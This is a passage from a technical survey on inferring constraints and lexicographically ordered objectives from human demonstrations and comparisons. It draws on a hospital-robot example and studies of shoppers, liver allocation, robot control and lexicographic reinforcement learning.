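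The experiments needed far fewer. A simulated four-legged robot had to cross a maze whose walls it could walk through for a penalty. With demonstrations of ten tasks, the algorithm matched the experts' reward and safety within one round, and later recovered most of the walls. A constraint learned from a single task included false walls that would have blocked more than half of the tasks. Learning ten constraints separately and then averaging them, or taking the highest value at each point, also failed. A corridor that only one task uses looks forbidden in the other nine, and those nine outweigh the one that shows it is safe. Pooling the demonstrations before learning avoids this.

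Restricting the candidate constraints can also help. When Kim and colleagues allowed the constraint to depend only on speed, or only on position, a single task was enough to recover the true limit. When the expert was noisy, the recovered limit was no longer exact, but the learned policy earned more reward than the expert and was just as safe. The error in the limit may still matter on other tasks.

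### Choosing where to look

A learner need not wait for informative errands to come up by chance. Yue, Li and Liu consider one that starts without knowing how its environment behaves, moves through it, and sees an expert's choice in each state it visits. Their first strategy, BEAR, goes wherever the possible error in the estimated cost is greatest. Up to logarithmic factors, it needs at most

σ²SA / ((1 − γ)²ε²)

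samples, for S states, A actions, a discount factor γ and an accuracy ε. The quantity σ grows as the smallest difference in reward between an avoided action and the expert's policy shrinks, and halving that difference can quadruple the bound. Slight temptations are therefore the hardest to learn from, as one would expect.

Their second strategy, PCSE, explores only with policies that could still turn out to be optimal, that is, policies with high estimated rewards that roughly keep within the estimated budget. Its guarantee is at least as good as BEAR's, and improves when the budget is tight or forbidden actions cost much more than permitted ones. On the four grids, where 5% of moves were random, PCSE needed the fewest samples, though the other strategies, including random exploration, eventually reached similar performance. Either method would be hard to use in a hospital, because porters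 would have to show what they would do from wherever the robot had wandered, and BEAR does not limit the robot's wandering into the ward.

The guarantee also covers only the set of feasible costs and does not identify the true one. With unlimited samples, the learner would know this set exactly, but the set would still include every positive cost for entering the ward. More exploration on the same errand cannot narrow it, because the porters' choices on that errand are already known. Narrowing it requires asking the porters or using a new errand, such as those Qiu and colleagues design to test an uncertain boundary.

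*Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) tests a way of asking people for clearer demonstrations, though it is used to learn rewards rather than constraints. If a robot arm passes a laptop at a different distance in each demonstration, the person may not care about the laptop or may not have thought about it. Existing methods treat the inconsistency as a sign that the feature has little weight. The new method identifies which features the demonstrations leave unclear, explains this to the person, and asks for demonstrations that take those features into account. Real users gave more informative corrections after these explanations than after watching the robot or receiving no guidance.

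## Learning the order of known objectives from choices

Suppose a hospital knows that its porters have three objectives, which are low exposure to infection, little noise near sleeping patients and short trips, and wants to learn only how the porters rank them. This is a much smaller problem than finding an unknown ban, because three objectives have only six possible orders, and two informative choices can be enough to identify the right one. Most research on learning lexicographic preferences takes this form. Hüyük, Zame and van der Schaar (2022) point out in *Inferring Lexicographically-Ordered Rewards from Preferences* that existing methods need someone to supply the attributes and then learn only their order.

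### A greedy search for the order

Suppose a porter chose between two routes on six occasions. The table compares the route the porter took each time with the one the porter turned down.

| Choice | Exposure | Noise | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Better | Worse | Worse |
| 2 | Better | Worse | Better |
| 3 | Tie | Better | Worse |
| 4 | Tie | Better | Better |
| 5 | Tie | Tie | Better |
| 6 | Better | Tie | Better |

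An objective can come first only if the porter never took the route that was worse on it. Choices 1 and 2 rule out noise, and choices 1 and 3 rule out time, so exposure comes first. The learner then deletes choices 1, 2 and 6, which exposure explains. In the remaining three choices, the porter never took the noisier route but once took the slower one, so noise comes second. Noise explains choices 3 and 4. Time comes last, which is consistent with choice 5.

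Schmitt and Martignon (2006) prove in *On the Complexity of Learning Lexicographic Strategies* that this greedy search always finds an order that fits every choice if there is one. When such an order exists, the search can always pick the highest objective in that order that it has not yet used. The remaining choices tie on everything above that objective, so none of them can contradict it. The search may instead pick another objective that no remaining choice contradicts, but this deletes only choices that the objective explains correctly, and the rest still fit the original order. With 16 objectives, the search checks an objective at most 136 times, although there are about 21 trillion possible orders.

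A simpler method scores each objective separately by how often it favors the chosen route when the two routes differ on it. Psychologists have proposed a rule of this kind, take-the-best, as a model of how people guess, for example, which of two cities is larger. In the table, exposure is right three times out of three, time four out of six and noise two out of four. Ranking by these scores puts time above noise, which contradicts choice 3. The ranking is wrong because noise's score counts choices 1 and 2 as errors, although exposure had already decided both. Schmitt and Martignon give a four-choice example in which the method fails in the same way.

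Choices 1 and 3 alone would have been enough. The first shows that exposure outranks both other objectives, since the porter gave up quiet and speed to reduce exposure, and the third shows that noise outranks time. Without choice 3, noise and time could go in either order, and the search would pick one arbitrarily. The search finds an order that fits the choices, which may not be the porter's own. More choices help only if they put the objectives in conflict in new ways. Schmitt and Martignon show that the number of random examples needed to predict new choices well grows only in proportion to the number of objectives.

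Orders are easy to learn partly because the learner assumes that one exists. From a single 6-minute detour round the ward, it ranks avoiding exposure above saving time and predicts that the porter would accept a detour of any length. A finite penalty for exposure would explain the trip equally well. The choices show which objective the porter favoured when two conflicted, but the strict priority is an assumption of the model.

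When every objective is yes-or-no, the distinction disappears. Schmitt and Martignon note that comparing two lists of yes-or-no answers in order of priority is the same as comparing two binary numbers. Weights of 4, 2 and 1 for exposure, noise and time would therefore reproduce the strict order. These weights fail once an objective is measured in amounts, because enough minutes can outweigh one entry.

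Objectives that vary by degree also need a significance threshold, below which differences are ignored. Without one, a porter who saved 10 minutes by accepting an extra one-in-a-billion risk of infection would appear to rank time above safety. In the basic method, someone has to set this threshold beforehand.

### When no order fits every choice

Suppose there is a seventh choice, in which a porter runs through the ward in an emergency. The chosen route is worse on exposure, ties on noise and is better on time. Every objective now contradicts at least one choice, so no order fits all seven. Schmitt and Martignon's search picks the objective with the fewest contradictions. Exposure has one and the other two have two each, so the search produces the same order as before, with one error. The basic method of constraint inference is more fragile, since a single emergency trip removes the ban.

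The greedy search can also return an order much worse than the best one. One of Schmitt and Martignon's examples has six objectives and six choices. One objective, say speed, explains four choices and contradicts two. Four others each contradict a different one of the choices that speed explains and tie on the rest. The sixth ties on all six choices. The search puts speed last, because speed contradicts two choices and the others contradict at most one, and the resulting order gets all six choices wrong. An order with speed first gets only two wrong.

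Finding the order with the fewest errors is NP-complete. Schmitt and Martignon prove this by translating a well-known hard problem, vertex cover, into a set of choices. In a hospital, the problem is to put cameras at as few junctions as possible so that every corridor has a camera on at least one end. Each junction becomes an objective, and speed is added as another. Each junction also gets a choice that speed explains and the junction's objective contradicts. Each corridor gets a choice that speed contradicts and the objectives for both its ends explain. An order can explain a corridor's choice only by ranking at least one of its ends above speed, and each junction ranked above speed causes one error. A learner that could always find the order with the fewest errors could therefore always place the fewest cameras.

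Under the standard assumption that P and NP differ, no efficient algorithm can even guarantee to stay within a fixed multiple of the smallest number of errors. *Randomized Algorithms for Lexicographic Inference* (Kohli, Boughanmi and Kohli, 2019) studies products that all have the same attributes, each at one level, as when every tablet computer has one brand and one price. For such data, the best order is still hard to find, but efficient algorithms can guarantee a useful approximation to the largest number of choices explained. The paper's algorithm gives each level a score, adds random noise to the scores, sorts the levels by score and keeps the best order from 1,000 attempts.

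The difficulty hardly matters for the number of objectives that a hospital would list. Yee, Dahan and colleagues (2007) found an exact method in *Greedoid-Based Noncompensatory Inference*. The number of errors an objective adds depends on which objectives come before it, but not on their order, so the learner can work out the best order for every pair of objectives, use those results to find the best order for every set of three, and so on. Ten objectives have only 1,024 sets to consider, and even 16 objectives, with 65,536 sets, took under two seconds on a laptop of the time.

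Even the order with the fewest errors can be wrong. If exposure and time conflicted on only three recorded trips, and two of those were emergencies, the best-fitting order would put time above exposure, and more computation would not correct that.

### Orders that depend on circumstances

Suppose the porters use a noisy corridor by day to save 2 minutes, but take a slower, quieter one at night. Neither habit is a mistake, but no fixed order of noise and time fits both.

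*Learning conditionally lexicographic preference relations*, by Booth, Chevaleyre and colleagues, represents such preferences as a tree. In its example, a shopper prefers any laptop to any desktop. Among laptops, colour matters next, and she prefers yellow to black. Among desktops, the type of disc drive matters more than colour, and she prefers black to yellow. To compare two computers, one follows the branch they share from the top of the tree to the first attribute on which they differ, then applies the preference given there.

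The hospital's tree could have the time of day at the top. Both routes on any one trip have the same time of day, so it decides no choice, but it splits the tree into a day branch, where travel time outranks noise, and a night branch, where noise outranks travel time. Booth and colleagues build these trees with a similar greedy search, trying at each branch to find an attribute that contradicts none of the choices still undecided there.

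They distinguish six kinds of tree by whether the order of attributes can vary between branches, and whether each attribute's preferred value can vary, is the same throughout but unknown, or is known beforehand. When some tree fits all the choices, the search finds one efficiently for five of the six kinds. The exception is a tree whose order can vary between branches while the preferred values are the same throughout but unknown. The search may then choose a preferred colour in one branch that contradicts choices in another. This problem should seldom affect a hospital, which knows beforehand that less exposure is better than more. If the choices contain errors, finding the best tree is NP-complete for all six kinds.

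An order that varies takes far more evidence to learn than a fixed one. With ten yes-or-no attributes whose preferred values are known, about 22 well-chosen questions are enough to identify any fixed order. A varying order, represented as a tree, can take about 750 by Booth and colleagues' formula. If the preferred values may vary too, the number of random examples needed can also grow exponentially with the number of attributes. Booth and colleagues point out that the same is true of decision trees, which work well in practice. *Learning Partial Lexicographic Preference Trees and Forests over Multi-Valued Attributes* (2016) supports their optimism, since its abstract reports learning highly accurate trees of a related kind from data.

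A tree flexible enough to fit more choices can also fit them with the wrong rule. If the records mark the porter's run through the ward as an emergency, the learner can add a branch for emergencies in which time outranks exposure, which may be the hospital's policy. If the records leave out the emergency but show that it was raining, the learner can fit the trip just as well with a branch for rain, and the robot would then cut through the isolation ward in wet weather.

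### Evidence from shoppers

Most of the evidence on whether people choose this way comes from market research. Yee and colleagues had 339 students rank either all 32 smartphones on offer or only those they would seriously consider. They found the order of "aspects", such as flipping open or costing $499, that best explained each student's ranking, and used it to predict how the student would rank two new sets of four phones. The strict orders predicted 74.5% of the new pairs correctly, and an ordinary weighted model predicted 74.3%.

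That near-tie is hard to interpret, because a weighted model can reproduce a strict order if each weight is larger than the sum of all the smaller ones. Yee and colleagues therefore tried a weighted model in which no weight could be more than four times another. The strict order predicted better than this model for 56% of the students and worse for 43%. In older data on 201 people who had rated computers, it did better for 58% and worse for 25%. But an unrestricted weighted model predicted the computer ratings best, getting 82.7% of pairs right, compared with 79.0% for the strict order. Many of these people evidently cared much more about some aspects than others, but the results don't show that they refused to trade one aspect for another.

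The studies also suggest that people seldom rank whole objectives. When Yee and colleagues required each student to finish with one feature before moving to the next, such as ranking all the brands before looking at the operating system, the share of correct predictions fell to 65.8%. In *Representation and Inference of Lexicographic Preference Models and Their Variants*, Kohli and Jedidi (2007) found that two-thirds of the people in their study of personal computers used some kind of lexicographic rule, but only one in five used a standard one. Yee and colleagues also describe an earlier study by Kohli and Jedidi with 69 people. For 67% of them, a statistical test found no significant difference in fit between weights that halved at each step and unrestricted weights, but such a test can easily miss a real difference when each person has made only a few choices.

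Dieckmann, Dippold and Dietrich (2009) got less favourable results with Yee and colleagues' method in *Compensatory versus noncompensatory models for predicting consumer preferences*. Their 142 participants ranked 18 skiing jackets and also rated each from 0 to 100. On average, the weighted model made fewer errors on jackets not used to fit it, 16.1% against 18.7% for rankings and 15.2% against 20.3% for ratings. The table shows how much the comparison depends on the restrictions placed on the weighted model.

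| Study | People | Weighted model used for comparison | Share predicted better by a strict order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yee and colleagues, smartphones | 339 | No weight over four times another | 56% |
| Yee and colleagues, computers | 201 | No weight over four times another | 58% |
| Dieckmann and colleagues, ranking jackets | 142 | Unrestricted weights | 35% |
| Dieckmann and colleagues, rating jackets | 142 | Unrestricted weights | 25% |

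People who favoured a strict order in one task did not consistently favour one in the other. Of the 50 participants whose rankings fitted a strict order better, only 16 also had ratings that did, and chance would have produced about 13. In the smartphone study, the strict order beat the restricted weights for 62% of students who ranked every phone, but for only 50% of those who first drew up a shortlist. If a strict order were a settled part of someone's values, it should hold however the question is asked.

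Kohli and colleagues present some of the strongest results in favour of strict orders. They gave 137 people 15 choices, each among three tablet computers. For 39% of these people, a lexicographic rule explained every choice. This is limited evidence for strict orders, because each rule could arrange 20 attribute levels to fit just 30 comparisons, and weighted models fitted to one person at a time also explained nearly every choice. Predictions are a better test, and the lexicographic rules got 82% of unseen comparisons right, compared with 76% for a weighted model that pooled information across people.

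The rules people used in the tablet study suggest that they may still have been willing to trade price against features. In the study, 46% of people put price first, and about half of those ruled out anything above $399. The tablets cost between $169 and $499, with drives of at most 128 gigabytes and screens of at most 10 inches. A buyer who thought none of these features was worth paying another $100 above $399 would reject every $499 tablet and appear to have an absolute limit, but might happily pay $499 for a much better machine. A narrow range of offers can make any large weight look like a strict priority, just as short detours do in the hospital example. People are also unlikely to hold money sacred, so a price limit is more plausibly a fixed budget or a quick way to shorten a list.

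Strict rules may matter most to shoppers when they are narrowing down their options. Yee and colleagues cite a study of camera buyers by Gilbride and Allenby, who estimated that 58% screened out cameras on one feature, 33% on two and 2% on three, while 8% weighed everything. Dieckmann and colleagues also consider it promising to combine strict elimination in a first stage with weighing in a second. A learner designed for this pattern would infer a few hard constraints and a weighted reward for the remaining options, and would not need a complete order of objectives.

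### Refusals to put a price on something

Shoppers mostly use strict rules to save effort, whereas the porters' rule is meant to protect patients. Kohli and colleagues note that people also choose lexicographically when they have emotional reasons to avoid a trade-off. Psychologists use the term protected values for things that people say they would not give up at any price, such as a human life or the survival of a species.

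Such refusals also occur in surveys that try to value the environment. Suppose researchers ask people how much compensation they would want if a developer drained a local wetland, and offer sums up to £1,000. Someone who turns down every sum may hold a protected value, but they may also want more than £1,000, or think that the developer has no right to buy consent. A greedy learner would put the wetland above money in all three cases. People also lose nothing by refusing a hypothetical offer, whereas a porter who takes a 40-minute detour to follow a rule loses time. The detour is therefore better evidence of how much the rule matters, though it shows only that the porter would give up at least 40 minutes to follow it.

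### Priorities in a robot's movements

Some robot controllers rank tasks in a strict order. For example, a two-armed robot may have to follow a separate moving target with each hand while both arms depend on the same torso. Engineers often give one task strict priority by restricting the other to joint movements that don't affect the first. Mathematically, they project the second task onto the null space of the first, which is the set of those movements.

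Suppose the left hand can reach its target only if the torso turns 10 degrees to the left, and the right hand needs 10 degrees to the right. With strict priority for the left hand, the torso turns the full 10 degrees left, and the right arm does what it can with its own joints. A weighted compromise that minimises the squared errors, with w times as much weight on the left hand, turns the torso

10 × (w − 1) / (w + 1)

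degrees to the left. That is 5 degrees when w is 3 and 9.8 when w is 99. A human teacher's movements vary by more than a fifth of a degree, so a few demonstrations could not distinguish the last case from strict priority.

In *Learning Task Priorities from Demonstrations*, Silvério, Calinon and colleagues (2017) learn the order itself. The user gives the method each task's target and a list of candidate orders, which can include every possible order. The method expresses the demonstrated movements in terms of each candidate and gives most influence to the candidates under which the demonstrations vary least. They taught a humanoid robot, COMAN, to favour its left hand with one set of demonstrations and its right hand with another, and the robot applied the learned priority when it tracked conflicting targets. In simulation, a second robot learned to rank its body position, hand positions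 and hand orientations. The learned order can also change during a movement, as the porters' order does at night.

Listing every order is practical for two or three tasks, which have two and six orders, but six tasks have 720. Silvério and colleagues describe an earlier method by Hak and colleagues that avoids listing orders by starting from a list of possible tasks. It finds a task that fits the robot's movements, removes that task's contribution, and repeats this on what is left. This resembles the greedy search, but it uses movements instead of choices.

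Other work in the same field assumes the order and learns something else. Silvério and colleagues mention a method by Towell and colleagues that assumes a strict hierarchy and extracts the lower-priority behaviour, and one by Wrede and colleagues in which the teacher demonstrates that behaviour separately before the main task. *Exploiting Ergonomic Priors in Human-to-Robot Task Transfer* (2020) uses knowledge of how people move their spare joints to separate the main task from the rest of a demonstration. The robot can then keep the task and replace the human's secondary movements with ones that suit its own body. All three methods assume a higher and a lower level, and do not use the demonstrations to test that assumption.

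Strict hierarchies also have two practical drawbacks. Each task uses up some of the robot's freedom to move, so a robot with few joints soon has none left for the lowest-priority tasks. Switching from one order to another can also make the robot jerk. Silvério and colleagues note that weighting the tasks instead avoids both problems but can't guarantee that the most important task succeeds.

### Priorities among driving rules

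Engineers usually rank the rules in a self-driving car's rulebook by hand. They might put avoiding collisions first, then leaving cyclists enough room, then staying in lane. To compare two manoeuvres, the car's software scores how badly each would break every rule, then compares the scores rule by rule, starting with the highest-ranked, until they differ.

Engineers can use people's judgements to test such a ranking without replacing it. If most people who watch two recordings prefer the car that crosses a lane marking to give a cyclist more room, their preference agrees with the ranking above and contradicts one that puts lane-keeping higher. An engineer could count the contradictions for the handwritten order, or run the greedy search on the same judgements to learn a new one. Learning a new order requires more trust in the data. Recordings in which a car hits someone will be rare, so the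 judgements may provide little evidence about the rules at the top of the list. The engineers' order should stand for those rules, even if another order fits the data slightly better.

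## Learning unknown objectives together with their order

Methods for learning an order need someone to supply a list of objectives, but often nobody can. The hospital's records might show how many minutes each trip spent in the ward, in the corridor outside it and near sleeping patients, but not which of those minutes the porters care about. Hüyük and colleagues propose lexicographically-ordered reward inference (LORI), which learns the objectives and their order together. LORI takes pairs of options, each marked with the one a person preferred, and looks for a short list of reward functions, in order of priority, that makes those preferences likely.

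### Better, worse or too close to call

Under an exact order, a minute difference in risk would override any delay, so LORI gives each objective a significance threshold ε. It also gives each objective a number α for how consistently people judge it. If option x scores d higher than option y on an objective, where d may be negative, the model gives

P(x is better) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(d − ε)))

P(x is worse) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(−d − ε)))

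P(no significant difference) = 1 − P(x is better) − P(x is worse)

The probability that x is better passes one half exactly when d passes ε. A larger α makes the change sharper. If there is no significant difference, the decision passes to the next objective, so the probability that the person prefers x overall is

P(better on 1) + P(tie on 1) × P(better on 2) + P(tie on 1) × P(tie on 2) × P(better on 3) + …

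Suppose the porters' first objective is to limit minutes of exposure and their second is to save time, with a threshold of 1 minute and an α of 5 for both. One route has half a minute less exposure than another but takes 3 minutes longer. The exposure comparison favours the slower route 8% of the time and ends in a tie 92% of the time. The quicker route wins nearly all the ties, so porters take it on about 92% of trips. If the slower route had 2 minutes less exposure, they would take it on 99% of trips, even if it took an hour longer.

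With one objective and a threshold of zero, the formula becomes the logistic model that most methods for learning from comparisons use. LORI therefore includes ordinary reward learning as a special case.

### Fitting the rewards and the thresholds

The designer chooses a form for the reward functions, such as weighted sums of the recorded features. Gradient descent then adjusts the weights and thresholds to maximise the likelihood, the product of the probabilities the model assigns to all the recorded preferences. No one has to specify which objective comes first, because the search covers every ordering of the same functions.

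Two options can also tie on every objective. The formula assigns the probability of such a tie to neither option, although every record has a winner. Taken literally, it makes every recorded preference more likely as the last threshold falls, so the best fit would have a last threshold of zero. Hüyük and colleagues nevertheless report a large last threshold in their study of liver transplants. They may have split final ties evenly between the two options when fitting, as they do when simulating data.

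The user has to choose the number of objectives, but a few are usually enough because a tenth objective, for example, matters only when two options tie on the first nine. In a simulation with ten true objectives and 10,000 comparisons, the error fell sharply as the number of learned rewards rose from one to three, fell more slowly up to seven, and then stopped falling.

An objective at the top of the order can go missing too, if all the options that people compare tie on it.

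### What demonstrations alone would require

LORI learns from comparisons, so to use a porter's trip round the building, it also needs the routes that the porter turned down. With three known routes this is easy, because each trip counts as a preference for the chosen route over the other two. In a larger building, the learner would need a model of the building to generate the alternatives, and an assumption that the porters had considered them.

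The learner would also need a rule for choosing among many options. The maximum-entropy model has one, but it requires a single reward for each route, while LORI has a list of rewards and thresholds. If outcomes involve chance, the learner would need an assumption about whether people compare average scores or the trips that actually resulted.

Comparisons have an advantage over demonstrations when the demonstrators are unskilled. An expert can recognise the better of two poor attempts, so the learner can end up with a better policy than the demonstrators'.

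### A simulated cancer clinic

Hüyük and colleagues tested this in a simulation of chemotherapy. At each of 20 steps, a clinician decides whether to give a treatment that cuts the tumour's volume by 15% and the patient's white blood cell count by 40%, before either recovers. The clinicians' first priority is an average white cell count of at least 5, and their second is a small tumour. The first reward stops rising at 5, so all treatment plans that reach that average tie on it.

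The simulated clinicians followed the best policy half the time and otherwise acted at random. A simulated expert then compared 1,000 pairs of their treatment records. The table compares LORI with two methods that learn a single reward. One learns it from the clinicians' demonstrations, and the other, T-REX, learns it from the expert's comparisons. The last column shows how often the expert's true preferences favoured each method's policy over the clinicians' own.

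| Method | Learns from | New comparisons predicted correctly | Policy preferred to the clinicians' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian IRL, one reward | Demonstrations | 88.1% ± 0.95 | 65.6% ± 1.1 |
| T-REX, one reward | Comparisons | 89.1% ± 0.61 | 65.7% ± 1.2 |
| LORI, two rewards | Comparisons | 92.4% ± 2.71 | 71.5% ± 3.8 |
| Best possible policy | | | 75.1% ± 1.3 |

LORI did best, but the evidence is weak because there were only five runs and LORI's results varied much more than the others'. In a direct comparison, the expert preferred LORI's policy to T-REX's 68.9% of the time (±15 percentage points). LORI had a second advantage: its rewards could level off at a learned cap, as the true first reward does, while the single-reward methods had to use plain weighted sums. A single reward with a cap might have closed some of the gap.

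When Hüyük and colleagues repeated the experiment with an expert who had a single reward, LORI and T-REX both predicted about 97% of comparisons correctly, so the extra reward function did not hurt LORI's accuracy. The expert preferred LORI's policy to the best possible one 54% of the time. This can happen because the best policy maximises the average reward, while the 54% measures only how often LORI's policy was preferred, not by how much.

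In another simulation, the order of priority between shrinking the tumour and protecting the patient's white cells switched at around age 40. Given the form of the switch, LORI estimated the age at which it happened and how sharp it was.

### Who receives a liver

Their second study used real decisions. When a donated liver becomes available in the United States, the allocation system matches it with one patient on the waiting list. Hüyük and colleagues treat this as a preference for that patient over everyone else waiting. Records for 4,070 patients and 3,942 livers gave them 2,450,718 comparisons. These provide far less evidence than the same number of independent comparisons would, because each allocation produces about 620 of them at once.

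They scored every possible match on two measures. Benefit is the number of days that the transplant should add to the patient's life. Need is higher the fewer days the patient should survive without it. T-REX learned the single reward

0.0086 × benefit + 0.0137 × need

which makes a day of need worth about 1.6 days of benefit, however large the difference between the patients. LORI learned two rewards:

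- First: 0.0001 × benefit + 0.0139 × need, with a threshold of 0.8944
- Second: 0.0562 × benefit + 0.0002 × need, with a threshold of 1.8830

The first reward depends almost entirely on need and the second almost entirely on benefit, so LORI found that need has priority. A difference in need becomes significant at 0.8944 / 0.0139, or about 64 days. If the less needy patient would gain 100 more days from the transplant, the small weight on benefit raises this threshold to 65 days. Hüyük and colleagues conclude that beyond 65 days the needier patient is guaranteed the liver, whatever the difference in benefit.

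The fitted model doesn't support a guarantee. With α set to 1, as it was here, a gap of 65 days gives the needier patient a 50% chance of winning on the first reward, a 14% chance of losing and a 36% chance of tying. A rival with much more to gain would win the ties, and so receive the liver almost half the time. The needier patient's chance reaches 99% only when the gap is about 395 days. A large enough difference in benefit also matters, despite the small weight on it. Taking the printed figures at face value, a rival who stood to gain ten more years would raise the cut-off from 64 days to about 91.

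The written rules of the US system already largely impose the order that LORI recovered. The system offers livers in order of a score that measures how sick patients are, and clinicians may then decline an offer in the hope of a more beneficial one. Recovering this order is a useful check on the method, but it reveals little about anyone's values. Hüyük and colleagues also don't report how well either model predicts the allocations, so the study doesn't show whether two ordered rewards fit better than a single reward in which large differences in need count more than proportionally.

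### Preferences that go round in circles

Thresholds make the model more realistic, but they can leave it without a best option. Suppose porters rank exposure above time and ignore differences of less than a minute on either.

| Route | Exposure | Total time |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2.2 minutes | 6 minutes |
| B | 1.6 minutes | 8 minutes |
| C | 1.0 minute | 10 minutes |

A and B differ by only 0.6 minutes of exposure, so the porters prefer A, which is quicker. They prefer B to C for the same reason. But C has 1.2 minutes less exposure than A, which is significant, so they prefer C to A. If a robot compares two of the routes and then compares the winner with the third, it always chooses the third.

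The differences between these routes come from an example by Hüyük and colleagues, who use the points (−0.6, 2), (0, 0) and (0.6, −2) with both thresholds set to 1. They state that with α at 1, each point beats the next, and the last beats the first, with probability above one half. But their formula gives 0.48, 0.48 and 0.55. Splitting final ties evenly raises these to 0.53, 0.53 and 0.56, which would make the statement true. With α at 10, the formula gives 0.98, 0.98 and 0.88 even without splitting ties, so the preferences do form a cycle.

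Hüyük and colleagues take the example to show that some preferences need more than one reward, since a single reward with a threshold never produces a cycle. The example also shows a risk for a hospital, where a robot that accepted every small improvement on its current route could move from C to B to A and onwards, adding 36 seconds of exposure each time, even though limiting exposure was supposed to come first.

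### When people decline to choose

In *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026) treat a person's inability to say which of two options is better as information. They allow four answers: the first option is better, the second is better, the two are equally good, or they are incomparable because each is better in some respect. From these answers, their model infers several unknown rewards but no order among them, so it is related to LORI but not a successor to it.

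The user must again supply the number of objectives. Drago and colleagues prove that with two or more objectives, no model that meets their basic requirements makes the fitting problem convex, so gradient descent may not find the best fit.

The two models suit different people. Someone with a strict order can rank any two options that differ on some objective, so they have no reason to call them incomparable. If porters called a quiet, slow route and a noisy, quick one incomparable, that would be evidence against a strict order of noise and time, but LORI's data cannot include such an answer.

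### Acting on a learned order

When a robot plans with a learned order, its estimates of exposure will almost never tie exactly, even when the true values do. Collecting more data does not solve this problem. In *When More Objectives Make Identification Easier*, Xue, Cheng and colleagues (2026) study how many samples a learner needs to find the best option when it already knows the order. Their theory requires that small changes in the options' true averages leave the answer unchanged. Two options that tie exactly for first place on the top objective don't meet this requirement, unless something other than the samples guarantees the tie. Planners therefore treat values that are close enough, or good enough, as tied.

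An early solution was to stop counting the top objective once it reached a sufficient level. *Multi-criteria Reinforcement Learning* (Gabor, Kalmar and Szepesvari, 1998) illustrates this with a donkey standing between two plates of food. If the donkey goes to one plate, a thief may take the food from the other, and if it guards both, it starves. Food counts only up to the amount that keeps the donkey alive, so all policies that provide this amount tie, and the number of stolen plates decides among them.

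Gabor and colleagues also adapted Q-learning, a standard method that estimates each action's long-run value from experience. Their version keeps a separate estimate for each objective. When it estimates an action's future value on the second objective, it considers only later actions that are among the best on the first. Hüyük and colleagues used this algorithm to train LORI's policies in the cancer study.

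The alternative to a fixed level is slack, which keeps every option that is within some distance of the best one available. The table shows how each rule applies to the three hospital routes.

| When exposure counts as tied | All routes open | Route C closed |
|---|---|---|
| The two routes being compared differ by less than 1 minute | No best route | A |
| Within 1 minute of the lowest exposure available | B | A |
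| Any exposure up to 2 minutes | B | B |

With slack, the robot can always choose a route, but its choice can depend on routes it doesn't take. Closing C makes the robot switch from B to A, because the lowest available exposure rises and A falls within the slack. A fixed level avoids this, but someone has to know in advance what level is achievable and good enough.

### How slack adds up

Slack becomes harder to control when a trip involves many decisions. Wray, Zilberstein and Mouaddib (2015), in *Multi-Objective MDPs with Conditional Lexicographic Reward Preferences*, give each objective a total slack δ and let each decision lose at most

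η = (1 − γ) × δ

where γ is the discount factor. Even if every decision uses its full allowance, the discounted losses add up to η / (1 − γ), which is δ. With a γ of 0.99 and a total slack of 10 seconds, each decision may lose a tenth of a second.

Wray and colleagues also let the order depend on the situation. In their example, a semi-autonomous car can drive itself only on main roads. When the driver is alert, travel time comes first, with 10 seconds of slack, and when the driver is tired, avoiding fatigue comes first. On real road maps, the planner chose direct routes for alert drivers and longer routes with more self-driving for tired ones. Across ten cities, the planner took 1.1 to 4.4 times as long to run as one that used a weighted sum.

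They prove that some of these policies are not optimal under any weighting of the same rewards. In their four-state example, the policy is to stay put everywhere. This is optimal in one pair of states only if the first objective has a weight of exactly one third, and in the other pair only if that weight is exactly two thirds. *Multi-Objective Planning with Contextual Lexicographic Reward Preferences* (Rustagi, Anand and Saisubramanian, 2025) also considers an agent whose order of objectives changes with context, and allows each context to have its own reward functions.

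Dividing the slack among decisions is cautious, but it can leave most of the slack unused. A worthwhile detour may exceed one decision's allowance even when the whole trip stays well within the total. In *Heuristic Search for SSPs with Lexicographic Preferences over Multiple Costs*, Miura, Wray and Zilberstein note that the resulting policy can be arbitrarily worse than the best one. They find an exact solution by solving a series of constrained problems. The planner finds the lowest cost on the first objective, then minimises the second cost while keeping the first within δ of that minimum, and so on down the list.

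The exact solution may be a random policy, and Miura and colleagues note that finding the best deterministic policy is NP-hard. Randomising is a serious drawback when a rule is strict. If the hospital allows a slack of 0.01 ward entries per trip, the exact planner uses it to send the robot through the ward on 1% of trips, as it would under a budget, and so breaks the rule. The cruder method of Wray and colleagues never sends the robot through the ward, because a single entry far exceeds the slack it allows for one decision.

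### How small the tolerance has to be

Skalse and colleagues also apply a tolerance, τ, to each decision, but only to absorb estimation errors. Their version of Q-learning keeps the actions whose estimated value on the top objective is within τ of the best, then compares those actions on the next objective. Gabor and colleagues' method is the special case where τ is zero.

They prove that their algorithm converges to the best policy under the strict order if τ is smaller than the smallest difference between the values of any two actions. This must mean the smallest nonzero difference, since the condition as printed would rule out exact ties, where the lower objectives matter most. Nobody can usually check the condition beforehand. For any other τ, they guarantee that the eventual loss on each of the top two objectives is at most τ / (1 − γ). With γ = 0.99, a tolerance of 0.01 minutes of exposure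 per decision could therefore add one minute.

They also developed a version that adjusts the whole policy. It improves the top objective quickly and the next one more slowly, under the constraint that the top objective must not get worse. On a grid with unsafe squares, this version earned the most reward among methods with similar levels of safety. The Q-learning version was the safest but earned no reward.

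In a third test, a car had to cross a busy junction, with avoiding collisions ranked above reaching its destination. Every algorithm caused about as many collisions as a car that acted at random, but learned to reach the destination more often. Skalse and colleagues describe this as failing gracefully. The same behavior could be unsafe in a hospital, where a robot that failed to learn to stay out of a ward would still learn the quickest way through it. Under a hard constraint, the same failure would at least show that the robot was not ready for use.

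### Robots that never arrive

Larger tolerances can prevent a robot from completing its task. Tercan and Prabhu (2024) show this in *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* with a maze in which reaching the goal comes first and avoiding bad squares comes second. In the hospital, this would mean putting delivery first and quiet near sleeping patients second.

Suppose a delivery earns a reward of 1, and the robot treats any value of at least 1 as good enough. If later rewards are discounted, only the final step of the trip has a value of 1. Every earlier action falls short, so the robot considers only the delivery and takes the shortest route, past the sleeping patients. Without discounting, every action that leaves the delivery possible has a value of 1. These actions tie, so noise determines which one the robot takes, and it can wait in an empty corridor forever.

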